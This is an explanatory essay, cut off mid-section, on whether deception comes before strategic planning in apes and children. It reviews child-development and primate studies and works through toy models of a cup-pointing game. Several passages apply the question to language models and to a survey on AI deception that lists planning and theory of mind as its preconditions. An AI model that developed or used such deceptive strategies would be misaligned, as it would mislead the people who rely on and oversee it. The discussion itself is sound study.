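# Why deception seems to come before strategic planning in apes and children: cognitive dependency or selection pressure

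## What would it mean for one ability to have to come before another?

Deception seems to come before planning in both apes and children. Apes mislead their rivals but show fewer signs of planning far ahead. Children tell their first lies at two or three years of age and plan competently only some years later. Researchers disagree about whether this order is real. If it is, there are two competing explanations.

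On the *dependency reading*, deception comes first because strategic planning requires it, or at least requires the abilities that deception uses, along with others. On the *selection reading*, deception comes first because the environment rewarded it first. Small deceits brought early benefits among rival apes, or among parents and siblings, but a different environment could have rewarded planning first. This reading draws partly on the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that competition within groups drove the growth of primate intelligence.

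Whether the order comes from cognitive dependency or selection pressure also matters for artificial systems. Developers train language models mostly by *next-token prediction*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. They train many systems further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the outcomes of a system's actions. Neither method much resembles the social life of apes or children. If strategic planning depends on deception, deception should still come first in these systems.

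### Deception, planning and what goes into them

An animal practises *tactical deception* when it uses an act from its normal repertoire in a way that makes another animal misread the situation, to the deceiver's advantage. For example, a subordinate ape might walk past hidden food without looking at it, then come back once a dominant animal has left. The definition doesn't require the ape to think about what the other animal believes; it may have learned only that the trick works. A *lie* requires more, because it is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it.

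*The cognitive psychology of planning* (Morris and Ward, 2005) describes planning as formulating, evaluating and selecting a sequence of thoughts and actions to achieve a goal. A simple form is *means-end planning*, which is doing one thing now to make another possible immediately, as when an infant pulls a cloth to bring a toy within reach. *Strategic planning* is choosing among sequences of several actions by their expected later results, including the responses of other agents. A claim about order therefore has to specify which two abilities it compares. Pulling a cloth may well come before telling a lie, but that would not settle whether tactical deception comes before strategic planning.

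Two other abilities may be ingredients of both deception and strategic planning. *Theory of mind* is the ability to represent what others want, know and believe. Its best-known part is *false-belief understanding*, the understanding that someone can believe something false. *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024) describes the standard test: Jill puts a toy in a drawer, someone moves it to a cupboard while she is away, and the child has to say where Jill will look. Younger children consistently say she will look in the cupboard, where it really is. *Executive function* is the set of processes people use to control their own thought and action. Diamond (2013) counts inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility as its core. A liar needs inhibition to hold back the truth and working memory to keep track of the story, and a planner needs them to resist the nearest reward and keep track of the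 later steps.

The word "order" is also ambiguous. A *developmental sequence* is the order in which abilities appear in an individual's life, and an *evolutionary sequence* is the order in which they appeared in a lineage. Either can look fixed or variable depending on how finely the steps are divided. *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* (Fischer and Bullock, 1984) shows this with pretend play. One child first masters the role of father, then adds that of mother, then makes the father direct the mother. Another child begins with the mother and ends with the mother directing the father. The two sequences differ in content at every step, but both go from one role to two roles to two roles in relation. "Deception before planning" is a very coarse description, and coarse descriptions make an order more likely to look universal.

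### Dependency and the relations that resemble it

Suppose that an ability B depends on an ability A. Write T(A, i) for the time at which A appears in case i, where a case can be a lineage, a child or a trained system, and count the time as infinite if the ability never appears. Strict dependency then implies

T(A, i) ≤ T(B, i) for every case i.

If ability B depends on ability A, the two may appear together, but B cannot appear without A. One genuine *inversion*, a case in which B appears before A, is enough to refute the dependency. But a consistent order is not enough to establish one. Nearly all children walk before they read, yet children who cannot walk still learn to read.

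"Appears" has to refer to when the ability arrives, not when the habit does. Otherwise, a child who plans well and could deceive, but has never had a reason to, would seem to reverse the order. The arrival also has to be measurable, which is difficult. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same inequality on language models. It chained simple tasks into composite ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals, and recorded when in training each task first passed a fixed level of accuracy. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite came no earlier than its components; in 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. More than a quarter of the comparisons therefore broke the order, even though each composite was built from its components. A model may solve the composite in a way its testers did not design,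 or the test of a component may be harder than using it inside the composite. The three worst violations all involved picking out the first letter of a word, which suggests something odd about that task.

Three other relations can produce the same order without any dependency. One is *facilitation*, in which having A makes B easier to acquire but isn't required. Knowing Spanish makes Portuguese easier to learn, for example, but many people learn Portuguese without it. Some machine learning research uses the word "dependency" for this weaker relation. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that draws an arrow from one skill to another if training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second.

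A *shared prerequisite* is an ability C that both A and B need. C must then come before each of them, but A and B could come in either order. In *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?*, Schidelko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a C behind false-belief understanding and thinking about the future. Their candidate was the ability to recognise that something is a representation and so might be wrong, whether it is Jill's belief about the toy or one's own prediction. In one task, children had to help a monkey put a bucket under the only hole from which a banana was certain to fall. Earlier research had found that children succeed at both kinds of task at around age four, but Schidelko and colleagues point out that this is not sufficient evidence of a common foundation. If there is one, the children who acquire one ability should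 also be the ones who acquire the other. Across four studies with 395 children aged three to nine, they found no robust correlations. This is only weak evidence against a common foundation, because each task in the first study had just one or two scored trials, so a real link could have gone undetected.

A difference in difficulty is the pattern most easily mistaken for dependency. Suppose that working memory grows steadily with age, and that A requires a child to keep three things in mind while B requires five. A will precede B in every child, even though B makes no use of A. To test for this, one has to reduce the memory load, for instance by showing the child the steps of a plan in pictures, and see whether B then appears early. Tests of planning are especially open to this confusion because, as Diamond (2020) warns in *Executive functions*, almost no measure of executive function draws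 on only one such function. For example, a child may fail a planning task because she cannot resist touching the pieces.

*Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind, and Executive Function* (2026), a study of children aged 4 to 7.5, shows how researchers try to distinguish a greater mental load from a new insight. If advanced theory of mind were only a more demanding version of the simple kind, executive function should predict later theory of mind at every stage. Executive function at age 4 did predict theory of mind at 7.5, but executive function at 5.5 did not. The researchers take this as a sign of conceptual change. A missing link at one age is rather weak evidence for that, but the same reasoning applies to planning.

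### A toy case with payoffs

On the selection reading, one ability can come before another because its net gain is larger. Suppose A brings a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1, while B brings a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.4, measured in offspring for a lineage, sweets or approval for a child, or reward for a trained system. The net gain is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. If the process always takes the available step with the larger net gain, A comes first, whether or not B depends on it.

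If the costs stay the same but the yields change to 0.15 for A and 0.6 for B, the net gains become 0.05 and 0.2. If the abilities are independent, B comes first. If B depends on A, A still comes first despite its smaller gain, because B can't develop without it. Facilitation would not be enough to put A first. Even if having A cut the cost of B from 0.4 to 0.3, developing B without A would still give a net gain of 0.2, compared with 0.05 for A.

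Finally, suppose A's yield falls to 0.05, a net loss of 0.05. A and B together would still bring in 0.15, but a process that keeps only immediately beneficial changes never keeps A. A B that depends on A may therefore never appear, though an independent B appears as before.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) let populations of small self-copying computer programs mutate and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logical operations on strings of bits, with larger bonuses for harder operations. The hardest operation marked every position where two strings matched. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all the simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded, even though those populations went through more variants on average (about 21.5 million against 12.2 million).

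In the same experiment, Lenski and colleagues also withdrew the reward from one or two simpler operations at a time, in 36 combinations, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved the hardest operation. They conclude that no particular simpler operation was essential. The prerequisite was therefore some simpler foundation, and any of several would do. This result is a little weaker than it looks, because an unrewarded operation can still arise as a by-product. A harmful step is not always a barrier either. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the hardest operation relied on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared, one step before. Strategic planning might likewise need some earlier social skill without needing deception in particular.

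### Telling the readings apart

With the payoffs first given, both readings lead to A before B, so observing that order once cannot decide between them. The dependency reading makes the order certain. For someone who knows nothing about the payoffs, the selection reading makes either order equally likely, so observing A before B only doubles the odds in favour of dependency. For someone who already thinks that social life made deceit useful early, the selection reading also makes the order nearly certain, so observing it barely changes the odds. Ten such cases would multiply the first person's odds by about a thousand, but only if the payoffs varied independently from case to case. A thousand children from similar homes would add little more evidence than one child, because their payoffs would be similar.

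Both readings can also be partly true. Dependencies limit which orders are possible, and incentives determine which of these occurs, how soon, and whether B occurs at all. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the hardest operation needed 35 instructions when it first appeared, and 22 of these also served simpler operations. So the operation evolved largely from older parts, which the programs had because those parts had been rewarded. Similarly, planning against a rival may depend on theory of mind while planning a route does not.

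What separates the readings is evidence from cases where they diverge. The table sets out what to expect under each relation.

| Relation | Can B come before A? | Effect on B of training A alone | If only B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| B depends on A | No | Removes an obstacle | B may never appear |
| A facilitates B | Yes | B comes sooner | B can come first, at a higher cost |
| Both need C | Yes | None, unless the training builds C | B can come first once C is there |
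| B is harder than A | Only if the task is made lighter | None, unless the training builds the common capacity | B appears when capacity suffices |
| No link, different payoffs | Yes | None | B comes first |

The most direct test is to look for inversions, cases where the supposedly later ability comes first. Wellman reports one within theory of mind. Children in Western countries grasp that people can hold different beliefs before they grasp that someone can be ignorant of a fact, while children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp these in the reverse order. So neither understanding can be a strict prerequisite for the other. But apparent inversions are often false. Third-order belief (what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks) includes second-order belief by definition, yet 20 of the 120 children in the first study by Schidelko and colleagues departed from the expected order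 of first-, second- and third-order tasks. The third-order task was a single question with two possible answers, so a child who guessed had an even chance of passing. Studies can also miss real inversions. Fischer and Bullock noted that most studies of uneven development could detect only differences in speed along a fixed sequence, because their designers had been looking for what children have in common.

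Researchers can also train the supposed prerequisite, A, and see whether the later ability, B, improves. An improvement fits dependency, but it fits facilitation equally well, and it fits a shared prerequisite if the training happened to strengthen that. A lack of improvement doesn't refute dependency either, since B may need other things that the learner still lacks. Training B in learners who lack A is a sharper test. If they acquire B and still lack A, B does not depend on A.

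The toy case suggests testing the two explanations by rewarding planning early and leaving deception unrewarded. If selection pressure explains the order, planning should then come first. If planning depends on deception, it should either appear only after deception or fail to appear. An experimenter can simply rewrite the rewards for programs. For children, the nearest substitute is to compare households and cultures that reward different things, but these also differ in many other ways.

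The remaining test is to compare independent lineages. An order that recurs where ancestry and payoffs both differ supports dependency, while an order that changes with the payoffs supports selection. But independent cases are hard to find. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, so a sequence that both inherited from it counts as only one case. Language models raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that models from four families acquired tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The agreement fell substantially when they measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed pass mark. All the models had also learned by predicting text, so a common incentive may account for some of the agreement that remains.

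## Do apes and children deceive before they plan?

Whether deception comes before planning depends largely on how strictly each is defined. A toddler who hides under the table to eat chocolate is deceiving someone by a loose definition, but perhaps not by a strict one. Anyone who defines deception loosely and planning strictly will find that deception comes first, almost regardless of what children and apes do.

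### Planning in the first year

Children begin means-end planning before their first birthday. Willatts (1984), in *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports*, gave infants objects they could get by pulling the support underneath. Nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring them a new object rather than a familiar one, while six-month-olds chose at random. When a barrier was in the way, the nine-month-olds removed it and then retrieved the object. They ignored the support when the object was not on it, so they were not simply pulling whatever was within reach.

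Babik, Baraldi Cunha and colleagues (2019), in *Means-end problem solving in infancy*, put the start a little earlier. They followed 23 infants from 6 to 24 months of age and found that intentional towel-pulling began at 6.9 months, but intentionally rotating a turntable to bring an object within reach began only at 10.8 months. Both tasks require understanding that moving a support moves whatever is on it, so the four-month gap probably reflects the movement required. Training also affects when infants succeed. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) cite work in which seven-month-olds learned to pull a cloth to reach a hidden object, which infants do without training by eight months.

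This is a modest kind of planning, because the object is close by, the reward is immediate and nobody else is involved. Still, Fagard (2014) describes a means-end task as the planful execution of a sequence of steps towards a goal, and the infants who cleared away a barrier before using the support carried out a short sequence.

### What parents report

The earliest ages given for deception come from parents' reports. In *The early deception survey (EDS)*, Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026) first asked 130 parents about their children's deceptions. The parents reported 16 types before the age of 47 months, the earliest at 8 months, and had typically seen an instance of deception within a day of filling in the survey. In two further samples, of 167 and 382, the 16 items were consistent enough to count as a single scale. The researchers predicted that a quarter of children would engage in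 at least one type of deception by 10 months, half by 16 months, three quarters by 24 months and 97.5% by 38 months.

*Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception*, a University of Bristol press release about the survey, describes two-year-olds who pretend not to hear a parent say it is time to tidy up, or shake their heads when asked whether they ate the chocolate. It also describes three-year-olds who exaggerate how many peas they have eaten, blame a ghost for the missing chocolate, or complain that a sibling hit them without mentioning that they hit first. Pretending not to hear fits the definition of tactical deception well, even if the child has learned only that silence postpones the tidying.

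The figures for the first year need more caution. According to the press release, a quarter of children "start to understand" deception by 10 months, but according to the paper, they engage in it by that age. The survey covered both, and recognising a trick is easier than playing one. "At least one of 16 types" is also a lenient threshold. If a parent has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting deception on any one item, and mistakes are independent across items, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, which is enough to produce the whole figure for 10 months. Producing the 75% at 24 months through mistakes alone would require an error rate above 8% per item, which is harder to believe.

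Other checks on the survey gave mixed results. Scores were consistent with parents' answers to another questionnaire about early social understanding, but did not predict later answers to it. In a sample of 85 children, scores were unrelated to performance on deception tasks in the laboratory. Either the parents were describing something else, or the tasks captured too little of what children do at home. The researchers compared two parents' answers in 28 cases and found strong agreement, but this may be partly because parents who live together share stories about their child. Agreement between parents and early-years educators was poor, but that comparison covered only 10 children, who may behave differently away from home.

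Earlier reports from adults gave much later ages. *Young children's emerging ability to make false statements* (2016) cites research in which parents and teachers noticed the first "lies" when children were between three and four years old. The ages may be later because these adults were reporting lies, and children can deceive by other means, such as hiding with a biscuit, long before they can tell a lie.

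### Lies in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers usually tempt a child to break a rule and then ask whether she broke it. Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, did this with 65 children aged two and three. After a game with two toys, an adult placed a third toy behind each child's back, told her not to look and turned away. CTV News' *Kids learn to lie as young as two, study finds* reported that 80% of the children peeked, and 40% of those who peeked denied it. Jarrett (2013), in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, reports that about a quarter of the two-year-olds lied, compared with 90% of the children over 43 months. When the adult asked what the toy was, 76% of the liars named it, revealing that they had peeked.

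These percentages are based on small numbers. Only 52 children peeked, so about 21 falsely denied it and about 16 of those gave themselves away. And a false denial is a lie only if the child means to mislead. A toddler who says "no" may not have understood the question, or may be saying what she wishes were true. To find out, researchers need to know how children who didn't peek answer, and this sample had only 13 of them.

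In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with 252 Polish children. Only 35% peeked, which left far more non-peekers for comparison. They counted 27% of the peekers as liars, close to the earlier figure for two-year-olds. But 40% of the children who had not peeked said that they had.

Among the children in Białecka-Pikul and colleagues' study who answered the question with a yes or a no, 12 of 37 peekers said no, as did 60 of 125 non-peekers. If children of this age were competent liars, nearly all of them would have said no, and if they were honest and understood the question, only the non-peekers would have. The results fit neither pattern. The two groups differed by 16 percentage points, which is not statistically significant on a simple comparison of proportions. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues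 conclude that these first lies are probably spontaneous rather than deliberate, which would mean that many of them are not lies by the stricter definition.

Hide-and-seek games give the child a clearer reason to mislead someone. Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989), in *Small-scale deceit*, watched 50 children aged two and a half to five play such a game on a board. They concluded that even the youngest used a range of deceptive strategies and knew that other people could hold false beliefs. That would put real deceit well before the age of about four, when children start to pass the standard false-belief test.

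Later experiments weakened this conclusion. *Three-year-olds' spontaneous lying in a novel interaction-based paradigm* (Heinrich and Liszkowski, 2021) reviews studies in which most children under four struggled to mislead a competitor into going to the wrong place once researchers added proper controls. Younger children would still physically stop the competitor from reaching the prize, so they understood the contest and wanted to win it.

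Heinrich and Liszkowski suspected that verbal instructions and questions made three-year-olds seem less capable than they were. In their experiment, a child knew which of two boxes held a sticker, and a puppet came looking for it. Nearly all the children helped a friendly puppet find the sticker. About half gave false information to a competitive puppet before it had asked anything. When the researchers asked children in advance what they would do, significantly fewer said they would lie. This looks like a small-scale case of deception before planning, though some of the children may have intended to mislead the puppet without being able to say so, because describing a plan is harder than having one.

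### Planning for a later need

To test whether children plan for future needs, researchers have to give them a reason to act now that will matter only later. Moffett, Moll and FitzGibbon (2017), in *Future Planning in Preschool Children*, describe several earlier attempts. When asked what to take on a trip to a waterfall, children aged three and older mostly picked a suitable item, such as a raincoat. By about age four, children who had found a locked chest in one room would choose the key from several objects in another room. In all these tasks, the solution was in front of the children and they only had to recognise it.

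Moffett and colleagues had children produce the solution themselves. In their study, 48 four-year-olds and 48 five-year-olds played a game in which they found pictures of objects as an adult named them. For half of the children, one picture, such as a banana, was missing, so they couldn't finish the round. The adult then took all the children to another room with paper and crayons, told them they would be going back, and asked if they wanted to pack anything. A child who was missing the banana and planning ahead would draw one. The other children had no reason to, because their picture had not been missing.

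Children of both ages drew more of the target objects when those objects had been missing from the game. The five-year-olds drew the missing objects more often than the four-year-olds did, and only the five-year-olds improved over the three rounds. All but two children could draw every target when asked to afterwards, so drawing skill was not the obstacle. Memory was not the main obstacle either. Half of the four-year-olds who faced a missing picture remembered more of the missing objects than they had drawn, so they did not always think to draw what they knew was missing.

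The study included no children under four, so it can't show when this ability begins. It also tested only one step. An adult led the children from room to room and prompted them to pack, and Moffett and colleagues point out that the task doesn't show whether children can put several steps in order.

Psychologists often test planning with puzzles such as the Tower of London, in which the player rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a target in as few moves as possible. An obvious first move may block a later one, so the player has to look ahead. Young children can solve the shortest problems, but performance on longer ones keeps improving through the school years, so there is no single age at which children succeed.

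| What the child does | Age | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a support to get an object | 7 to 9 months | Experiments by Babik and colleagues and Willatts |
| Removes a barrier, then uses the support | 9 months | Experiment by Willatts |
| Deceives in at least one way | 25% by 10 months, 50% by 16, 75% by 24, 97.5% by 38 | Parents' reports to Hoicka and colleagues |
| Falsely denies peeking | About a quarter of peekers at 2 to 2.5 years | Experiments by Evans and Lee and Białecka-Pikul and colleagues |
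| Misinforms a competitor unprompted | About half at 3 years | Experiment by Heinrich and Liszkowski |
| Chooses an object for a later need | 3 to 4 years | Earlier experiments that Moffett and colleagues review |
| Makes an object for a later need | 4 years, more reliably at 5 | Experiment by Moffett and colleagues |
| Solves longer puzzles such as the Tower of London | Improves through the school years | Puzzle scores, which depend on the number of moves |

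Whether deception or planning comes first depends on which rows one compares. Children use a support before the age at which half of them have deceived anyone, even by their parents' generous count. They begin to mislead a competitor and to choose an object for later at around three or four, so neither clearly comes first. Deception comes years earlier only if one compares the simplest deceits with planning for a later need or with long puzzles. Complicated deception also comes late. Most of the children who lied in Evans and Lee's study failed at the first follow-up question, and children begin to fit their lies to the physical evidence only at about four or five.

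These ages come from different groups of children, so they cannot establish the order within any one child. But parents of half the children reported no deception by 16 months, well after infants start using supports to get objects. Many children therefore seem to plan in this simple sense before they deceive, unless parents are missing many early deceptions, which they may be because the most successful ones go unnoticed.

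### Apes that save tools

Apes also plan further ahead than is usually assumed. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a particular tool. They then blocked access to the reward and let each ape choose among the right tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room and wait an hour, or 14 hours in one version, before coming back. The apes chose the right tool more often than the quarter of the time expected by chance. Osvath and Osvath (2008) let chimpanzees and an orangutan choose between a piece of fruit right away and a tool that would bring a better reward later. The apes often chose the tool.

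An ape might do this without any thought of the future. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated Mulcahy and Call's experiment with a model that learns only by association. The model stores a value *v* for taking an action in a given situation, and a value *w* for the situation itself. Suppose that action B in situation S leads to situation S′, which has an inborn value *u* (high for food, zero for a tube). The model then updates both stored values:

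change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here α is the speed of learning, which can differ between the two equations. Suppose α is 0.5 in both, food is worth 1 and all other values start at zero. The first time an ape uses a tube in the apparatus and gets food, the value of the apparatus rises to 0.5. The next time it takes the tube and arrives at the apparatus, the value of taking the tube rises from 0 to 0.25. The food then raises the value of the apparatus to 0.75, and on the third round the value of taking the tube reaches 0.5. The useless objects never lead to food, so their values stay at zero. When the ape later has to choose, it tends to take the tube because past rewards have made taking it valuable, and it doesn't have to imagine coming back to the apparatus.

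Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in the ape study and in a similar one with ravens. They show that association could produce the behaviour, but not that it did. However, Osvath and Karvonen, whose chimpanzee study is described below, point to an experiment in which chimpanzees failed to learn to bring back an item that they could exchange for food, despite extensive reward training. If association were enough, that training should have worked.

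The same objection applies to deception, since an ape may mislead a rival purely out of learned habit. If we count this as deception, we can't consistently refuse to count tool-saving as planning because association could explain it. Apes both deceive and plan if learned habits count, but the evidence for both becomes doubtful if they don't.

Apes can also solve problems that take several steps. In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012) put food out of reach of chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos, and gave them tools too short to reach it. The apes used the short tools to fetch longer ones, and spontaneously used up to three in sequence. But they preferred the longest tool however far away the food was, which suggests they were following a rule of thumb at least as much as planning for the specific problem.

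Evidence from the wild is sparser. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports that male orangutans' long calls indicate where they will travel over about the next day, though the researchers do not determine the mechanism. The lack of observations in the wild is also weak evidence that apes lack an ability. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* (Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2026) notes that wild bonobos rarely use tools but captive ones use them in many ways.

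### The chimpanzee that hid his stones

One chimpanzee planned and deceived in the same act. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) describes Santino, the dominant male at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. Since 1997 he had been collecting stones from the moat around his island and storing them for hours before throwing them at visitors. He threw them during dominance displays, which gave people some warning.

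Three times on the first day of the 2010 season, Santino displayed with pieces of concrete in his hand, the guide moved the visitors back, and he did not throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked towards them calmly with two pieces of concrete, stopped to take a bite from a floating apple, and threw when he was in range. The next day, after the visitors had again backed away and left, he carried a heap of hay out to the island, set it down near their viewing area and put projectiles under it. When they came back an hour later, he threw one from under the hay without displaying first.

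Over the season, Osvath and Karvonen recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them hidden under hay or behind logs or a rock. Santino didn't display before any of the eight throws they saw him make with hidden projectiles. With visible projectiles, he displayed before seven of eight throws or attempted throws. He hid projectiles only when no visitors were in view, and only on days when he had already seen some. Osvath and Karvonen infer that he was preparing to deceive people who were not there. They don't claim that he had a theory of mind, since he may have understood only what blocks a line of sight.

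The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. Osvath and Karvonen treated each projectile as a separate choice to show that Santino hid more of them than chance would predict, but he often put several in the same place. He is also only one animal, and he threw nothing the following year. Still, he had been storing stones for 13 years before anyone saw him conceal them, so his planned deception seems to have grown out of planning that he already did. He may well have misled other chimpanzees long before that, so this doesn't establish when he first deceived.

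### The order that survives

Studies of living apes can't show which ability evolved first, because a species that now has both could have acquired either one first. The evidence from children contradicts the broad claim that deception comes before planning, since simple planning appears at least as early as simple deception and probably earlier. Only planning that requires a child to compare several steps before acting clearly appears later than both. Strategic planning as defined here probably demands even more than the Tower of London task, in which the balls don't respond to the player's moves.

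Deception therefore can't be a prerequisite for planning in general. It might still be one for strategic planning, but strategic planning also demands more memory and self-control, which could alone explain why it appears late.

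## Does deception need planning, or planning need deception?

To find out whether strategic planning could depend on deception, we need to compare the computations each requires. In a simple game, an adult hides a sweet under one of two cups while a child watches. An opponent who didn't see where the sweet was hidden comes in, and the child points to one of the cups. The opponent then looks under one cup and takes the sweet if he finds it. Otherwise, the child keeps it.

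Psychologists have used versions of this game to train young children to deceive. A child can win by habit, by working out one lie at a time, or by managing the opponent's trust over many rounds.

### Deceiving out of habit

A child who deceives out of habit only has to remember how well each action has paid. Suppose she stores a value V for pointing to the empty cup. V starts at zero, and each time she points there it changes as follows:

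change in V = 0.2 × (reward − V)

A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, and the learning rate (α in Lind's model) is 0.2. After one win, V is 0.2. After two it is 0.36, and after five it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The child becomes more likely to point to the empty cup with each win, but she has stored nothing about the opponent, and she could learn to press a button for sweets in the same way.

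She also has to point to the empty cup once, by accident or out of curiosity, before a reward can strengthen the habit. That is less likely if honest pointing has been rewarded until now. *Can brown lemurs (Eulemur fulvus) learn to deceive a human competitor?* describes four lemurs that had learned to show a cooperative trainer which of two bowls held food. The researchers then added a competitive trainer, who kept the food whenever a lemur indicated the right bowl. In the first experiment, no lemur found a tactic that worked with both trainers. *Lemurar som lurar* (2006), a short notice in the Norwegian psychology journal Psykologtidsskriftet, reports similar work in which one of three lemurs began pointing to the wrong bowl, and the experimenter rewarded it for doing so.

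A deceptive habit can persist without working every time. The Scientist's *Can Monkeys Mislead?* describes monkeys that gave false alarm calls, mostly within two metres of a feeding platform. The calls made at least one nearby monkey flee 40% of the time, which let the caller feed more freely. If each successful call counts as a reward of 1, the rule above would bring the value of calling to about 0.4 on average, which would sustain the habit if keeping quiet was worth less.

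### Working out a single lie

A child who models her opponent's beliefs can lie in the first round, before anyone has rewarded her for lying. Let p be the probability that the opponent believes her, and suppose that an opponent who doesn't believe her looks under the other cup. Pointing to the empty cup then wins with probability p and pointing to the full one with probability 1 − p, so she should lie if p is above one half and tell the truth if it is below.

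A child with a belief model also adapts faster when the opponent changes strategy. Suppose a child who deceives out of habit has won five times, and the opponent then starts looking under whichever cup she doesn't point to. The value she gives false pointing falls by a fifth with each loss, from 0.67 to 0.54, 0.43, 0.34 and 0.28. If she values honest pointing at 0.3, she will lose four times before she prefers it. The child with a belief model can switch as soon as she realises that the opponent no longer believes her.

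A lie in the first round is therefore better evidence of a belief model than a lie in the tenth. But it isn't conclusive, because the child may have learned the habit from games at home. The same problem affects animal studies. In *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, dogs indicated an empty location to a competitive partner even though they got no food from that partner wherever they pointed. Rewards within the experiment can't easily explain this, but habits from elsewhere might, and some dogs may have expected their owner to give them the leftover food.

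The belief model can be more detailed than a single probability. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, note that people fit their lies to what the hearer believes, even when they themselves believe something else. They propose that liars also consider what the hearer may know privately. In the cup game, a child who suspects that the opponent peeked should realise that pointing to the empty cup will fail and expose her as a liar.

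### Saving the lie for later

Now suppose the child plays ten rounds against an opponent who believes her until he catches her lying, and from then on ignores her and guesses. She has two choices in each round, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences to compare. In general, N decisions with K options each produce Kᴺ sequences (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*), so nobody plans far ahead by checking every one.

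If every round is worth one sweet, she should lie at once. She wins the first sweet and has an even chance of each of the other nine, for an average of 5.5. If the last round is worth 20 sweets instead, lying at once wins an average of 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15. Pointing honestly nine times and then lying gives up the first nine sweets but wins all 20 in the last round. Waiting is better whenever the last prize is more than ten sweets.

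A child who considers only the current round will lie immediately, because that wins a sweet. So will a child who considers only the first nine rounds, because the large prize comes in the tenth. Even a child who can look further may miss the plan if she discards unpromising sequences early. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best route required accepting large losses to reach later gains. People explored several branches but dropped those that looked unpromising. In the cup game, the best sequence begins with a loss, so anyone who drops every sequence that starts that way will never find it.

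The figure of 1,024 overstates the difficulty for someone who understands the game. After the first lie, where the child points no longer matters, so only 11 plans differ in effect: to lie first in one of the ten rounds, or never to lie. Experience can also replace some of the search. In the "plan-until-habit" scheme that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, a planner searches a few steps ahead and then relies on learned values for later steps. A child who had learned that being trusted is valuable could delay her lie without thinking about the tenth round.

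A child would rarely find this scheme by trial and error alone, because random pointing would produce nine honest points followed by a lie in only one game out of 1,024. Habit therefore explains long schemes less well than it explains other kinds of deception.

### Lying as a kind of planning

The cup game suggests that deception might need planning. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, make the fullest case for connecting the two. They argue that people use theory of mind to change what others think and do, as well as to predict it. In their account, planning means using a causal model to simulate the effects of possible actions and choosing the action with the highest expected value. A deliberate lie fits this description because the liar chooses what to say for its effect on someone else's belief.

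In the main example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and thinks it is in the north car park, but it is in the south one. Grace wants him to find it without their colleague Luke learning where it is. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south car park. Both men will believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he will go there and see the truck. People don't normally announce free T-shirts to help someone find lunch, so Grace is unlikely to have learned this trick from past rewards. She has to work out how a new belief will combine with each man's desires.

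The model also has to be causal. Suppose Harold uses the south door only when he knows the truck is in the south car park. Which door he uses then predicts where he will eat, but telling him to use the south door won't change where he eats, because he will walk out and turn north. With a purely predictive model, Grace can't tell which of the things correlated with Harold's lunch plans would change those plans.

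Schwarzentruber (2017) makes a similar point formally in a set of lecture slides, where producing lies "reduces to epistemic planning", or planning about what people know. The liar has a goal and a set of possible actions, some of them lies, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This reduction shows that a good enough planner could lie, but it doesn't settle whether lying always requires planning.

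Research on AI deception also tends to put planning first. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists three essential preconditions for deception: perception, which includes theory of mind; planning, which includes long-term planning and strategic reasoning; and performing, which includes persuasion and tool use. If all of these were strictly necessary, strategic planning would have to come before deception or at the same time.

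However, the survey's definition of deception is too broad to require such a demanding list of capabilities. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's and acts reasonably on it, in a way that benefits or could benefit the signaller. The signaller doesn't have to intend any of this. A child who points to the empty cup out of habit meets these conditions without planning anything. The list fits long schemes much better than single lies. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues say only that these capabilities "correlate with deception", which is easier to defend.

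Ho and colleagues make a stronger argument, but for a smaller claim. Choosing between two cups by predicting what an opponent will believe is planning in their sense, but it involves only one step. That makes it closer to an infant pulling a cloth to reach a toy than to strategic planning. So deliberate deception needs planning, but only the simple kind that children already show in their first year.

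### How much habit can explain

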